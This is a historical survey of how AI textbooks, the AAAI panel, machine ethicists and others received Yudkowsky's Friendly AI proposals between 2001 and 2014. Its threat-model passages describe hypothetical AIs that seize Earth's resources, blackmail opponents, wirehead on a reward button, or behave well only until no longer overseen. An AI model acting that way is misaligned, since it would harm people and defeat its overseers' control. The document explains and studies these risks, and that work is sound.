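# How textbooks, academics and popular science received Friendly AI, 2001 to 2014

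## What Friendly AI meant in the Singularity Institute's own writings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, introduced the term Friendly AI in 2001. It refers both to an AI whose goals reliably benefit people and to the techniques needed to build one. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that began in 2000 and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He capitalised "Friendly" to distinguish it from ordinary friendliness. An AI could be Friendly in his sense without warmth, good manners or a humanlike instinct for friendship. Between 2001 and 2014, textbook authors, philosophers, machine ethicists, AI researchers and journalists judged the idea. Their main sources were three texts by Yudkowsky: a very long online monograph from 2001, a paper from 2004 and a book chapter from 2008.

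### The argument behind the name

The argument starts from an idea much older than the institute. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, and the mathematician I. J. Good described a mechanism in 1959, as Muehlhauser (2012) recounts. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a sufficiently intelligent machine can design a better one, which can design a better one again, and human intelligence soon falls far behind. In 1965 Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers called it the Singularity, according to Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), also use the newer term for a quite different scenario, in which people use technology to enhance their own minds and bodies.

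Yudkowsky emphasized how fast the intelligence explosion might go. In his 2008 chapter, he compares it with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists stacked uranium and graphite slowly, layer by layer, but the pile became self-sustaining in one afternoon, once each fission set off slightly more than one further fission on average. Yudkowsky applies the same arithmetic to an AI that rewrites itself. Progress dies out if each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, but compounds if it leads to 1.0006. The analogy shows that a sudden jump could follow slow AI research, but not what the ratio for a real AI would be. Yudkowsky asks readers to accept only that such a jump may happen.

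The other half of Yudkowsky's argument is that intelligence implies nothing about the goals it will serve. Yudkowsky (2006), in the August 2006 draft of the chapter, mocks the contrary assumption as the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone who commits this fallacy reasons that because a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds, could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. This reasoning doesn't explain why the superintelligence would aim to bake them. He finds the same gap in the arguments that a powerful AI will wipe out humanity because it could, or will save millions of lives with new medicine because it could. He held that nobody can predict from an AI's intelligence alone whether it will harm or help people, so he was not forecasting a robot revolt.

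### The three texts

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a design for Friendly AI in about 280 pages. The institute self-published it on 15 June 2001, without peer review, and invited academics and futurists to comment. Its first page carries praise from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler.

The monograph splits the work into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting a particular decision right, acquisition means building an AI that can learn what is right, and structure means building one that wants to learn it. Yudkowsky thought structure was the problem unique to Friendly AI, because an AI with a sound structure could correct its programmers' mistakes about content. His goal system has a single top-level goal, Friendliness, and every other goal is valuable only for what it is expected to contribute to Friendliness.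 For example, programmers who want the AI to concentrate on improving itself before it helps the people around it should give it their own reason, that a more capable Friendly AI will do people more good later. They should not make self-improvement a separate goal that outranks Friendliness. The monograph bases content on volition, so the AI should not cause involuntary pain or death, should try to relieve them, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

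Yudkowsky's scenarios look extreme, partly on purpose. He borrows a rule from bridge engineers, who plan for ten times the traffic they expect. A designer of Friendly AI should likewise assume that the system will reach superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it will have advanced nanotechnology, that it could hide its thinking, and that the first version has to work. He weighs the stakes along with the odds, so a 0.1% chance of an AI with power over billions of lives counts about as much as the certainty of a traffic-control AI with power over a few million. He also thinks the ultra-rapid takeoff is the most likely course of events, so critics could fairly attack it as a forecast and not only as a safety margin.

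*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated the part of the theory about content. The institute again published the text itself, in May 2004, without peer review. In the paper's running example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. It is actually in box B, so giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky proposes that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

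In the paper, Yudkowsky sketches how agreement would work. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled preference held by 60%, so a simple majority would not decide the outcome. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering humanity towards one particular future. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young Friendly AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is not a procedure anyone could program. He calls some of the central quantities ad hoc and assumes that a generally intelligent AI would do the extrapolating.

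Yudkowsky added a note to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* saying that it had gone out of date in two days. The LessWrong Wiki's entry on the paper, from a site close to the institute, attributes this to the paper's confusion between a procedure for setting an AI's initial course and a description of a nice place to live. Yudkowsky also warned that choosing the AI's task was not the pressing problem. He listed three jobs: keeping a goal constant in a system that modifies itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and finding a framework for the goal that does not wipe out the human species. He considered the last the hardest, and called arguments over content easy, fun and distracting. Coherent extrapolated volition was therefore only one part of Friendly AI, and one that Yudkowsky thought premature.

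Of the three, only the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), was first published by an academic press. It fills 38 pages of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection. Yudkowsky thanks thirteen people for comments, including both editors, but it is unclear whether independent referees also read the chapter. He argues that the problem is real and difficult and that the usual reasons for dismissing it are bad, but he does not propose an architecture.

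Outsiders could read the chapter well before the book came out. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) sent a draft to several mailing lists that June, called it the new standard introduction to Friendly AI and asked that links to *Creating Friendly AI* point to it instead. Yudkowsky (2007) also offered the draft free on his website. After June 2006, an outside writer who treated the 2001 monograph as the institute's current introduction was relying on a text its author had replaced. In 2012 the volume by Eden and colleagues included a shortened version of the chapter, with nearly the same wording, under the title "Friendly Artificial Intelligence".

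### Four features of the idea

1. People have to design the goals and cannot just hope for good ones. Yudkowsky draws the comparison with civil engineering. No engineer can say whether an arbitrary structure will carry a 30-ton vehicle, but an engineer can design one particular bridge that will. The task for AI is likewise to choose and build one system whose good effects its makers have grounds to assert, and general predictions about what "AIs" will do are beside the point.

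2. The goals must stay stable when the system rewrites itself. Yudkowsky put this first among the requirements in 2004 and thought it relatively straightforward in theory. The 2006 draft answers the objection that an AI with access to its own code will throw off any constraint. Ability is not motive: a person who does not want others to die will not knowingly swallow a pill that makes murder enjoyable. An AI might still change itself by mistake, so the draft suggests that it could verify each change by formal proof, much as engineers verify chips with 155 million transistors. Yudkowsky leaves that idea as a sketch.

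3. Friendliness is not a list of prohibitions laid on an unwilling machine. Yudkowsky rejects "endless lists of proscriptions for hapless AIs to follow", and jokes that a programmer who starts to think of "controlling" the AI loses the licence to practise. He does not reject safeguards. A Friendly AI should agree to them and help build them, since a programming error or a stray flipped bit could produce a mind that it would itself regard as unFriendly. His point is that safeguards against a hostile will come too late: once the AI has stopped wanting to be Friendly, the programmers have already lost.

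4. The default outcome is bad. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose fixed goal is a reward button that users press when it pleases them. Such an AI may go on to fill the solar system with ever larger numerical records of its own reward. The 2006 draft adds an argument from the range of possible minds, in which all of humanity occupies one tiny dot. The size of that range proves little by itself, because engineers do not pick minds at random. Yudkowsky needs a further premise, and he has one: researchers may pile up working algorithms until the whole is intelligent, with no deep understanding of how it works, and believe without good grounds that it will be friendly.

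The 2001 monograph and the 2008 chapter differ most in how easily Yudkowsky expects an AI to grasp what people mean. The monograph treats stories of a djinn who grants wishes to the letter as mostly a human projection. People who decide to cross a street do not wonder whether "crossing" means paving it over, so minds can evidently get an intention right, and Yudkowsky wants to build one that will. He is much warier in the chapter. The code is the AI, he argues, so there is no separate AI to receive the code as an order and hand it back if the result looks wrong. He now calls writing code that does what its programmers meant a major technical challenge.

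The proposed remedies also differ. In 2001 he relied on an architecture that tolerates error, and he thought that even an informal teacher acting on gut instinct might succeed with a well-built learner. The chapter calls for designs that their makers understand, with proof as one way to keep goals stable. It is also more pessimistic. The monograph advises designers not to give up hope too soon, since planning for the worst may take less work than they expect. The guess in the chapter is that the problem is probably solvable but that nobody will get around to solving it in time.

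### Technical and philosophical failure

Yudkowsky divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into technical and philosophical failures, though he admits that the border between them is thin. In a technical failure, the code does not do what its programmers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the programmers tried to build the wrong thing, so the system would not help anyone even if it worked as planned.

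The chapter illustrates technical failure with a story about the US Army, which Yudkowsky concedes may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly sorted another 100 photographs that they had held back, but it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. The story shows how a system can pass a test despite having learned the wrong thing, if the test data share an accidental pattern with the training data. Yudkowsky worries that an AI's whole period of development could be such a test. The AI would behave well while its programmers were smarter than it was, and go wrong once it had powers that nobody had been able to test. He was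 mainly criticizing a design by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who disputed the comparison.

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is an AI instructed to bring about communism. He argues that the early communists combined a value judgement, that people should be happier and better off, with a false prediction that communism would make them so. A programmer who made communism an AI's goal would be treating a means as an end, and no later evidence about the results could lead the AI to reconsider. The same would hold for libertarianism or any other favourite system. A better design lets the AI work out the facts for itself. Programmers who lived before Copernicus could in principle have built an AI that discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, provided they understood inference better than they understood astronomy.

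### The main outside responses, by date

- December 2005: Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, calls the 2004 paper an improvement on the institute's earlier guidelines and objects that it discounts politics before the Singularity.
- 2006: Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answers the draft chapter's criticism of his own design.
- 2009: Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discuss Friendly AI in *Moral Machines*, a book on machine ethics.
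- 2009: Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig summarise the 2008 chapter in the third edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.
- 2010: the philosopher David Chalmers publishes a long analysis of the Singularity.
- 2011: Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of *The New Atlantis*, argue there that nobody can guarantee friendly behaviour in a machine.
- 2012: *Singularity Hypotheses* prints a reply by Colin Allen after Yudkowsky's chapter.
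- 2013: James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* takes the subject to general readers.
- 2014: the physicist Max Tegmark mentions Friendly AI in *Our Mathematical Universe*, and Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*. Bostrom is a borderline case as an outsider, having co-edited the 2008 volume.

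## The AI textbook's view: a design problem students should know about

Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, of Google, probably introduced more students to Friendly AI than any other outside writers. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 post on the web forum LessWrong, reports that 1,200 universities used their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and that it was the 25th most cited publication in computer science. It is unclear how many of those students reached the discussion in chapter 26 of 27, but Russell and Norvig also used the term in chapter 1 of the third edition, published in 2009.

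Russell and Norvig describe a group of prominent researchers who wanted the field to return to its first ambition of building machines that think, learn and create. Researchers in a related, newer subfield, artificial general intelligence (AGI), were looking for one algorithm that can learn and act in any environment. Russell and Norvig add, "Guaranteeing that what we create is really Friendly AI is also a concern", and cite Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and a paper of the same year by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The concern therefore applies to AGI, which held its first conference only in 2008, and hardly to the search engines and speech recognisers that most of their readers would go on to build.

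### Three ways to do harm

In section 26.3 of their chapter on the philosophy of AI, which covers ethics and risks, Russell and Norvig list six things that might go wrong. People might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, or lose their sense of being unique. They might use AI systems for bad ends, or find that nobody is accountable for what the systems do. Last, the success of AI might mean the end of the human race. According to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a 2013 summary with long extracts, the first five risks get a paragraph or two each and the sixth gets three and a half pages.

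Russell and Norvig treat the sixth risk as an engineering question, asking whether an AI system poses a bigger risk than traditional software. They look for sources of risk in the components that the rest of the book teaches students to build.

One such component is state estimation, the system's running guess about what is going on in the world. Even if its goal is sound, a missile defence system that wrongly detects an attack might launch a counterattack and kill billions.

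Another is the utility function, the rule for scoring outcomes that the system tries to maximise. Suppose the designers want to minimise human suffering and express this as an additive reward, a score that falls each year by the amount people suffer. People will always find a way to suffer, even in paradise, so every year with people in it lowers the total, while a year without people leaves it unchanged. The best plan is therefore to end the human race as soon as possible, at least if the killing causes less suffering than it prevents. The system's reasoning is correct and the designers meant well, but they left everything else they valued out of the score.

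The remaining component is the learning function, which might change the system into one with unintended behaviour. Russell and Norvig call this the most serious of the three dangers and the only one unique to AI, so they discuss it at the greatest length.

The textbook's discussion begins with I. J. Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion and includes the proviso at its end. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Others often dropped that clause. One LessWrong commenter noticed it in the textbook extract, then found it missing from the Singularity Institute's web page about the Singularity. Good's argument explains why drift could be worse than a nuisance. Engineers can reset a spam filter that has learned the wrong lesson, but perhaps not a machine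 that has redesigned itself far beyond their understanding.

### The passage on Friendly AI

Russell and Norvig mention futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, then discuss Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics before turning to Friendly AI. Under these fictional laws, a robot must not harm a human being, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority. They write that Yudkowsky goes into more detail about how to design a Friendly AI.

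Russell and Norvig define friendliness as a desire not to harm humans. They say Yudkowsky wants designers to build it in from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the robot will learn and change. They call this a challenge of mechanism design, the branch of economics and AI that sets rules so that self-interested agents together produce a desired result. In their view, designers need a system of checks and balances within which AI systems can evolve, and utility functions that stay friendly as the systems change. A LessWrong reader soon doubted that Yudkowsky had described the challenge as mechanism design.

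Two invented cases show why this is hard. In the first, people in 1800 build a super-powerful AI with the prevailing morals of their time, and today it is fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote away from women. The example is meant to rule out a fixed utility function. The AI's builders would have considered it a success because it kept exactly the values they gave it, and designers today are no better able to tell which of their own convictions will look monstrous in two centuries.

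In the other case, designers tell an AI how to revise its values. The AI observes that humans think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are so primitive. Human brains are primitive compared with its own powers, so it concludes that it may kill humans. It has revised its values using an argument that people accept when applied to insects, so allowing an AI to change its values does not help unless the rule for changing them is also right.

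Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was an attempt to avoid both of these failures. The AI would follow people's extrapolated wishes rather than the opinions of any one century, which avoids the 1800 problem. But the programmers still have to get the extrapolation right, so the proposal doesn't answer the insect argument.

Russell and Norvig finish with two examples of machines that have no moral task. Omohundro had suggested that even a harmless-looking chess program could endanger society. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, had imagined that a program working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over all the resources of Earth to build bigger supercomputers to help with the proof. Russell and Norvig conclude that a program that can learn and alter itself needs safeguards, even if its owner only wants it to play chess or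 prove theorems.

These last examples don't fit well under the heading of learning. Minsky's program pursues its original goal throughout, by means its makers failed to exclude, so the flaw is in its utility function, as with the machine that minimised suffering. Learning and self-alteration make the program powerful enough to be dangerous, but they don't change its goal. Russell and Norvig later moved the chess example to a place where it fits better.

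### The second edition and the fourth

The worry was in the textbook before Yudkowsky wrote his chapter. Section 26.3 of the second edition (2003), in the chapter *Philosophical Foundations*, has the same title as the third edition's section and almost the same list. Its fourth item is the loss of privacy rights, where the third edition has the use of AI for undesirable ends. The final item, the end of the human race, has the same wording in both. Russell and Norvig open the 2003 section by asking whether people should develop AI at all. They answer that if its effects are more likely to be bad than good, workers in the field have a moral duty to redirect their research. The concern goes back to the first edition (1995), which ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", as Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019).

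Russell and Norvig had therefore recognized without the Singularity Institute's help that success might be dangerous. The third edition added the term "Friendly AI" for the task of preventing that danger, and described the task as a design problem.

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) moved the task to chapter 1, no longer under the name Friendly AI. There Russell and Norvig criticise what they call the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fully specified objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, where the objective comes with the game, but badly for a self-driving car. A car with the strict goal of safety would never leave the garage, and nobody can say in advance exactly how much risk, or annoyance to other drivers, a quicker journey is worth. They call the problem of matching the machine's objective to people's true preferences the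 value alignment problem. Researchers can reset a system in the laboratory, correct its objective and try again, but they lose that option once a capable system is at work in the world.

Russell and Norvig return to the chess machine here, now in their own voice, and use it to illustrate a problem with objectives instead of learning, which suits the example better. A machine able to reason beyond the chessboard might blackmail or hypnotise its opponent, or seize extra computing power. They consider this behaviour the logical result of making victory the sole objective, not a sign of insanity.

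Yudkowsky's chapter remains in this introductory discussion only as a citation, alongside Omohundro's paper, for the statement that people had raised concerns about creating artificial superintelligence. The discussion omits the AI of 1800 and the argument about insects, but the fourth edition does answer the dilemma those two cases posed. It proposes machines that aim to achieve human objectives but are aware that they are uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine would not be built to defend a fixed set of opinions from 1800, and it would have a reason to ask before acting on a new inference.

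The book uses a simple case to show that a robot also has a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the robot is unsure whether a plan will help or harm its owner. If it goes ahead, its expected result is the average of the possible gains and losses. If it first lets the owner decide, and the owner stops it whenever the plan would do harm, the losses become zeros and the gains remain. Asking is therefore better as long as the robot assigns any probability to harm. This result assumes that the owner judges the plan correctly, and Russell and Norvig concede that people's preferences may be inconsistent, both within one person and across a group.

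In one sentence of the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig write that if superhuman AI were a black box from outer space, it would be wise to be cautious about opening it, but people design AI systems, so an AI that took control would be the result of a design failure. Yudkowsky had made much the same point with his bridge example.

### Other books for students

Russell and Norvig's attention to the subject was not typical of AI textbooks. David Poole and Alan Mackworth published a rival textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in 2010. In its section *Social and Ethical Consequences* they discuss robot warfare, driverless cars, care for the elderly and Asimov's laws, which they call interesting if perhaps naive. They allow that autonomous agents could take unanticipated actions beyond human control, and they mention that the computer scientist Bill Joy called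 in vain for a moratorium on robotics, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. But they place the robot that turns on its makers alongside Frankenstein's monster in "our collective subconscious", and they discuss neither Friendly AI nor an intelligence explosion. They complain that much of the debate on robot ethics presupposes technical abilities that nobody yet has.

The AI pioneer Nilsson (2010) came nearer to Friendly AI in his history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*. He quotes the same passage from Good as Russell and Norvig do, including the proviso about docility, and adds a 1987 prediction by the mathematician Jack Schwartz that artificial superintelligences would create "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history". He finds some of Kurzweil's forecasts rather outlandish and leaves readers to judge the Singularity for themselves. He also introduces the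 Singularity Institute, though he dates its founding to 2004, four years late. He quotes its promise to confront "both the opportunity and the risk" but does not explain the risk. *Nils Nilsson’s AI History*, a LessWrong post, reports that the book never mentions friendliness, under that name or another, although that idea connected Good's argument to the institute.

### The AAAI panel

In the same year as the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, a group of leading researchers gave a more official opinion. In 2008, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society, had commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and Bart Selman of Cornell University led a panel of 25 people, including Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Manuela Veloso.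 Mackworth was also a member, as was the roboticist Sebastian Thrun, whom Russell and Norvig list among the third edition's contributing writers. Russell, Norvig and Yudkowsky were not on the panel.

The AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel's brief mentioned Good's intelligence explosion, the "singularity" of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and Asimov's laws. After months of discussion by email and phone, nineteen of the members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. In July some of them presented highlights at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena, according to its programme (IJCAI 2009). An interim report followed in August.

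Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. But they describe a shared sense that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some panellists also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" better, distinguish different kinds and learn how likely each was. The group suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, and focusing on shorter-term matters such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and smoother handovers between machine and human control.

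These suggestions are in some tension, because the panel proposed to reassure people about the odds while some of its members were asking for the work that might establish them. Horvitz and Selman refer to a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort", but the interim report does not give one. The closest it comes is a remark about the pace of progress. The organisers had chosen Asilomar partly for its symbolism, since molecular biologists met there in 1975 to agree on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman stress that the biologists faced sudden advances and met amid a moratorium, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their field somewhat disappointing. That is a fair argument against urgency in 2009, but it does not address the textbook's argument about what a badly specified goal would do in a powerful system, whenever one arrives.

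Horvitz and Selman did not discuss that argument either. They traced the hopes to Kurzweil and similar writers, and the fears to popular novels and films about robots out of control. They did not mention Yudkowsky or Friendly AI in the report. A student who read both would have learned from the textbook that friendliness was an unsolved design problem, and from the panel's report that the fear of losing control came mostly from fiction.

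Eden and colleagues reprinted *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* in *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2012, with two replies. The abstract still promised a final report. In the first reply, the machine learning researcher Itamar Arel read the panel's view as reflecting disappointment and frustration in a field that had waited too long for a breakthrough. He thought a breakthrough might well come in the not so distant future, with help from neuroscience, and pointed to deep learning as an early product of that influence. He argued that it would be better to assume human-level AI is plausible and ask how long people could still control its development, and that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

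Vinge's reply was much milder, although the AAAI had named his writings in the panel's brief. He agreed that AI research is only part of a very large human undertaking and that better tools for collaboration matter, and he considered those tools the most important means to a good outcome. He wrote that talk of the Singularity was only partly about avoiding disaster, and that nobody needed to plead alone for help, because more and more people would join in, mostly for happy reasons. Vinge believed in the Singularity but, unlike Yudkowsky, was nearly as relaxed about it as the sceptics on the panel.

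In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalls that the members saw a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings came from outside AI, and the panel felt that they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". By the time of the slides, he writes, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work after more than fifty years. Researchers could now connect their older methods of planning and reasoning to systems that could see and hear.

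### Russell's panel in Beijing

Russell had acted before most of them. At the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, in Beijing, he organised and chaired a panel called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?", nearly the title of that 1995 section. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, announced it for Friday 9 August. The speakers were Thrun, the institute's Anders Sandberg, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, and Henry Kautz, president of the AAAI until 2012.

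In *The Future of AI*, his slides for the session, Russell starts from what his colleagues already believed. They want to build intelligent systems, the more intelligent the better, and they think they can succeed. He adds that progress is accelerating, in contrast to the "somewhat disappointing" pace of 2009, and that an industrial and military race is under way. Success, he says, would then be the biggest event in human history, "and perhaps the last". He quotes Good's line about the last invention, this time without the proviso. He then asks what best and worst cases people could plausibly reach, whether the solutions are technical or societal, and what researchers should do now. The slides do not mention Friendly AI or any particular design.

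*IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) describes the session from Bryson's view as a panellist. It was on a Friday afternoon with no contributed talks after it, and several speakers had feared that the audience would go sightseeing, but the hall was full, with more people than many of the plenary lectures drew. When someone asked what the panel recommended, Russell, as Bryson remembers it, wanted AI researchers to think hard and get organised as the scientists working on biological weapons had done, and to do better than the physicists. Thrun was extremely optimistic and perhaps wanted people not to be afraid. The panel also argued over whether humanity ever faces existential threats. One of the optimists said that past catastrophes had destroyed only some group of people, never everyone, and Bryson answered that groups were getting bigger.

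The full hall showed interest, but Bryson's account records no common conclusion. Selman's slides are a better sign of how Russell's colleagues had begun to see him. Selman doubted that the field could agree to restrict its basic technologies, and thought it more promising to agree on safeguards, such as provable limits on what a system may do or separate AI modules to watch over it. He headed this proposal "Friendly AI by design" and put Russell's name beside it in brackets.

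## The machine ethicists' view: a speculative project beside their own

Russell and Norvig gave Friendly AI a few pages in a general AI textbook. Machine ethics, a smaller academic field, was entirely about how to make machines behave well, though mostly machines that already existed or soon would. Its researchers first met at an AAAI symposium in autumn 2005, according to Wikipedia's article *Machine ethics*, about a year and a half after Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

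Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) list eleven names for the field, including roboethics, artificial morals and cyborg ethics, and ending with Friendly AI. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, also gave "friendly AI" as one of the field's names in a talk about *Moral Machines*, the book he wrote with the philosopher Colin Allen (Wallach 2010). In practice, though, Wallach and Allen kept Friendly AI well apart from their own work, and they explained why in a series of texts between 2009 and 2012.

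### What machine ethicists were trying to build

Wallach and Allen (2009), in *Moral machines*, call the software of their day "ethically blind" because it made decisions without any explicit moral reasoning. They want to replace it with artificial moral agents, machines that take moral considerations into account when deciding what to do. To show the need, they cite the American power blackout of 2003, when software at the power plants began shutting them down and left people almost no time to step in.

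Wallach and Allen deliberately set a low standard for machine morality. In his review of *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Peter Danielson highlights their idea of functional morality. An agent has it if it monitors and adjusts its own behaviour in light of the harm it may cause or the duties it may neglect. It does not have to be conscious. Wallach and Allen compare such a machine to a chess program, which can win a tournament without anyone giving it the credit. A machine could likewise make acceptable moral choices even if nobody could ever hold it responsible for them.

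Most of the book is about how to build one. In a top-down design, programmers choose an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, the Ten Commandments or Asimov's laws, and write it into the machine. Wallach and Allen concluded that this was unworkable for real-time decisions. A utilitarian program, for instance, would have to work out how every available action affects everyone in time to act. They also doubted that any consistent set of principles could match people's complicated moral intuitions.

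A bottom-up design starts without a definition of what is right. The machine learns acceptable behaviour as a child does, or programmers let simulated agents evolve and hope that something like a moral sense appears. But a capacity that evolved in a virtual world may fail in the physical one. Wallach and Allen therefore favoured hybrids, but thought that even a hybrid would need more than reasoning, perhaps emotions, a body, social skills and some grasp of what people believe and intend.

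The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had a small working program by 2007. It took examples of ethical judgements in one narrow domain, drew a general principle from them and used the principle to guide its behaviour. It learned from cases, as in a bottom-up design, but produced an explicit rule that people could read.

Danielson thought that Wallach and Allen had given up on rules too soon. Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya had already programmed the principle of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of doing good but forbids them as means to it. They tested their program on puzzles about runaway trolleys, on which people from very different backgrounds tend to agree. Danielson also doubted that safe machines always need morals. A lift is in effect a robot train, but it never faces a trolley problem because its shaft keeps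 people off the track. He thought that, for the foreseeable future, lesser moral agents such as dogs were a more useful model than human ethics. Dogs can follow some rules while their owners stay responsible. Danielson thus found Wallach and Allen too ambitious, while readers close to the Singularity Institute complained that they were not nearly ambitious enough.

### The last chapter of *Moral Machines*

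Wallach and Allen left superintelligence to their final chapter, "Dangers, Rights, and Responsibilities". It opens with invented headlines, which Wallach read aloud in his talk, about robots marching on Washington for their civil rights, a trading program amassing a personal fortune, and the United Nations debating a ban on self-replicating AI. Wallach and Allen ask whether such headlines will appear this century or belong only in science fiction. They trace forecasts that human-level AI will arrive between about 2020 and 2050 to the assumptions that the mind is a kind of computation and that computing power will keep growing as it has. They also complain that the articles on building moral decision-making into robots were "a drop in the proverbial bucket" compared with what was written about speculative futures.

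Wallach and Allen open the chapter with the Singularity and the challenge of ensuring that machines at least as intelligent as people will be friendly to human concerns. They then turn to liability and legal rights for robots, and finally to public policy. They call the questions about rights futuristic compared with the book's aims, but say they do not want to ignore them entirely. On policy, they expect demands to restrict or even ban AI research, and they warn that legislators will find it hard to tell real social problems from issues that rest on "speculative projections".

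Wallach asks "how do we get from here to there?" twice in the talk, once about the Singularity and once about human-level AI. Allen pressed Yudkowsky on the same question four years later.

A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor, in a post also titled *Moral Machines* (2009), found the book mostly accurate as a survey but complacent about superhuman AI. Wallach and Allen mention an argument that any AI would value people because the diversity of their ideas would help it search for new ideas. The reviewer asks what would stop the AI from tampering with human minds to make them more diverse still. This is the kind of objection Yudkowsky makes, since such an AI would value people only as a means to diversity. The reviewer also found the pages on Friendly AI a bit confused. Wallach and Allen wonder whether its advocates were trying to calm fears about AI, whereas the reviewer had seen them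 working steadily to make AI researchers more afraid.

Michael Anissimov, a writer near the institute who promoted Friendly AI, was not disappointed. He called *Moral Machines* the first published book devoted exclusively to Friendly AI. In the Foresight Institute's *First machine ethics book*, J. Storrs Hall countered that his own *Beyond AI* (2007) came first, but he did not dispute the equation of machine ethics with Friendly AI.

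### Why superintelligence looked remote

Allen gave his reasons for doubt to a much larger audience in December 2011, in *The Future of Moral Machines*, an essay for *The New York Times*. He begins by admitting that machines able to follow moral principles, let alone understand them, are a long way off. He is sceptical about the Singularity, which he thinks rests on extrapolating the growth of computing power, and he says its "techno-optimists" believe the resulting machines will be essentially friendly. He thinks friendly AI would require considerable scientific progress on several fronts.

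Allen doubted more deeply the claim that intelligence is computation. He thought neuroscience, developmental psychology and the study of dynamical systems had shown that abstract rules for manipulating symbols capture little of the flexibility of intelligent behaviour. He still considered machine morality worth studying, because the same research had improved simulations of intelligent agents, and those simulations would increasingly run machines that work among people. Many of his colleagues regarded moral machines as a kind of joke because they believed machines do only what people tell them. Allen was therefore defending his field against philosophers who found it too fanciful, while criticising Singularity enthusiasts for ideas he considered more fanciful.

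The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy replied to him in an online forum. Dancy is a particularist, so he thinks a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may not count in another. He argued that nobody knows how to build a machine that follows moral principles in the right way, and that nobody should try, since wise people don't work from principles either. He said people want a machine that picks the appropriate response case by case. Dancy suggested that a connectionist machine, a network of simple connected units, might learn this from examples as children do. Engineers might then copy the result from one machine to the next, which is impossible with children.

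Allen agreed with much of this. He regarded principles as rules of thumb that point to things worth checking, and he thought no higher principle could settle every conflict between them. But he took Dancy to be saying that nobody had any idea how to produce subtle judgement in a machine. If that were true, he wrote, persisting would express only "a science fiction hope", which he had taken care to avoid. He defended machine ethics on the basis of what current or imminent technology could do, a standard Friendly AI could not have met in 2011.

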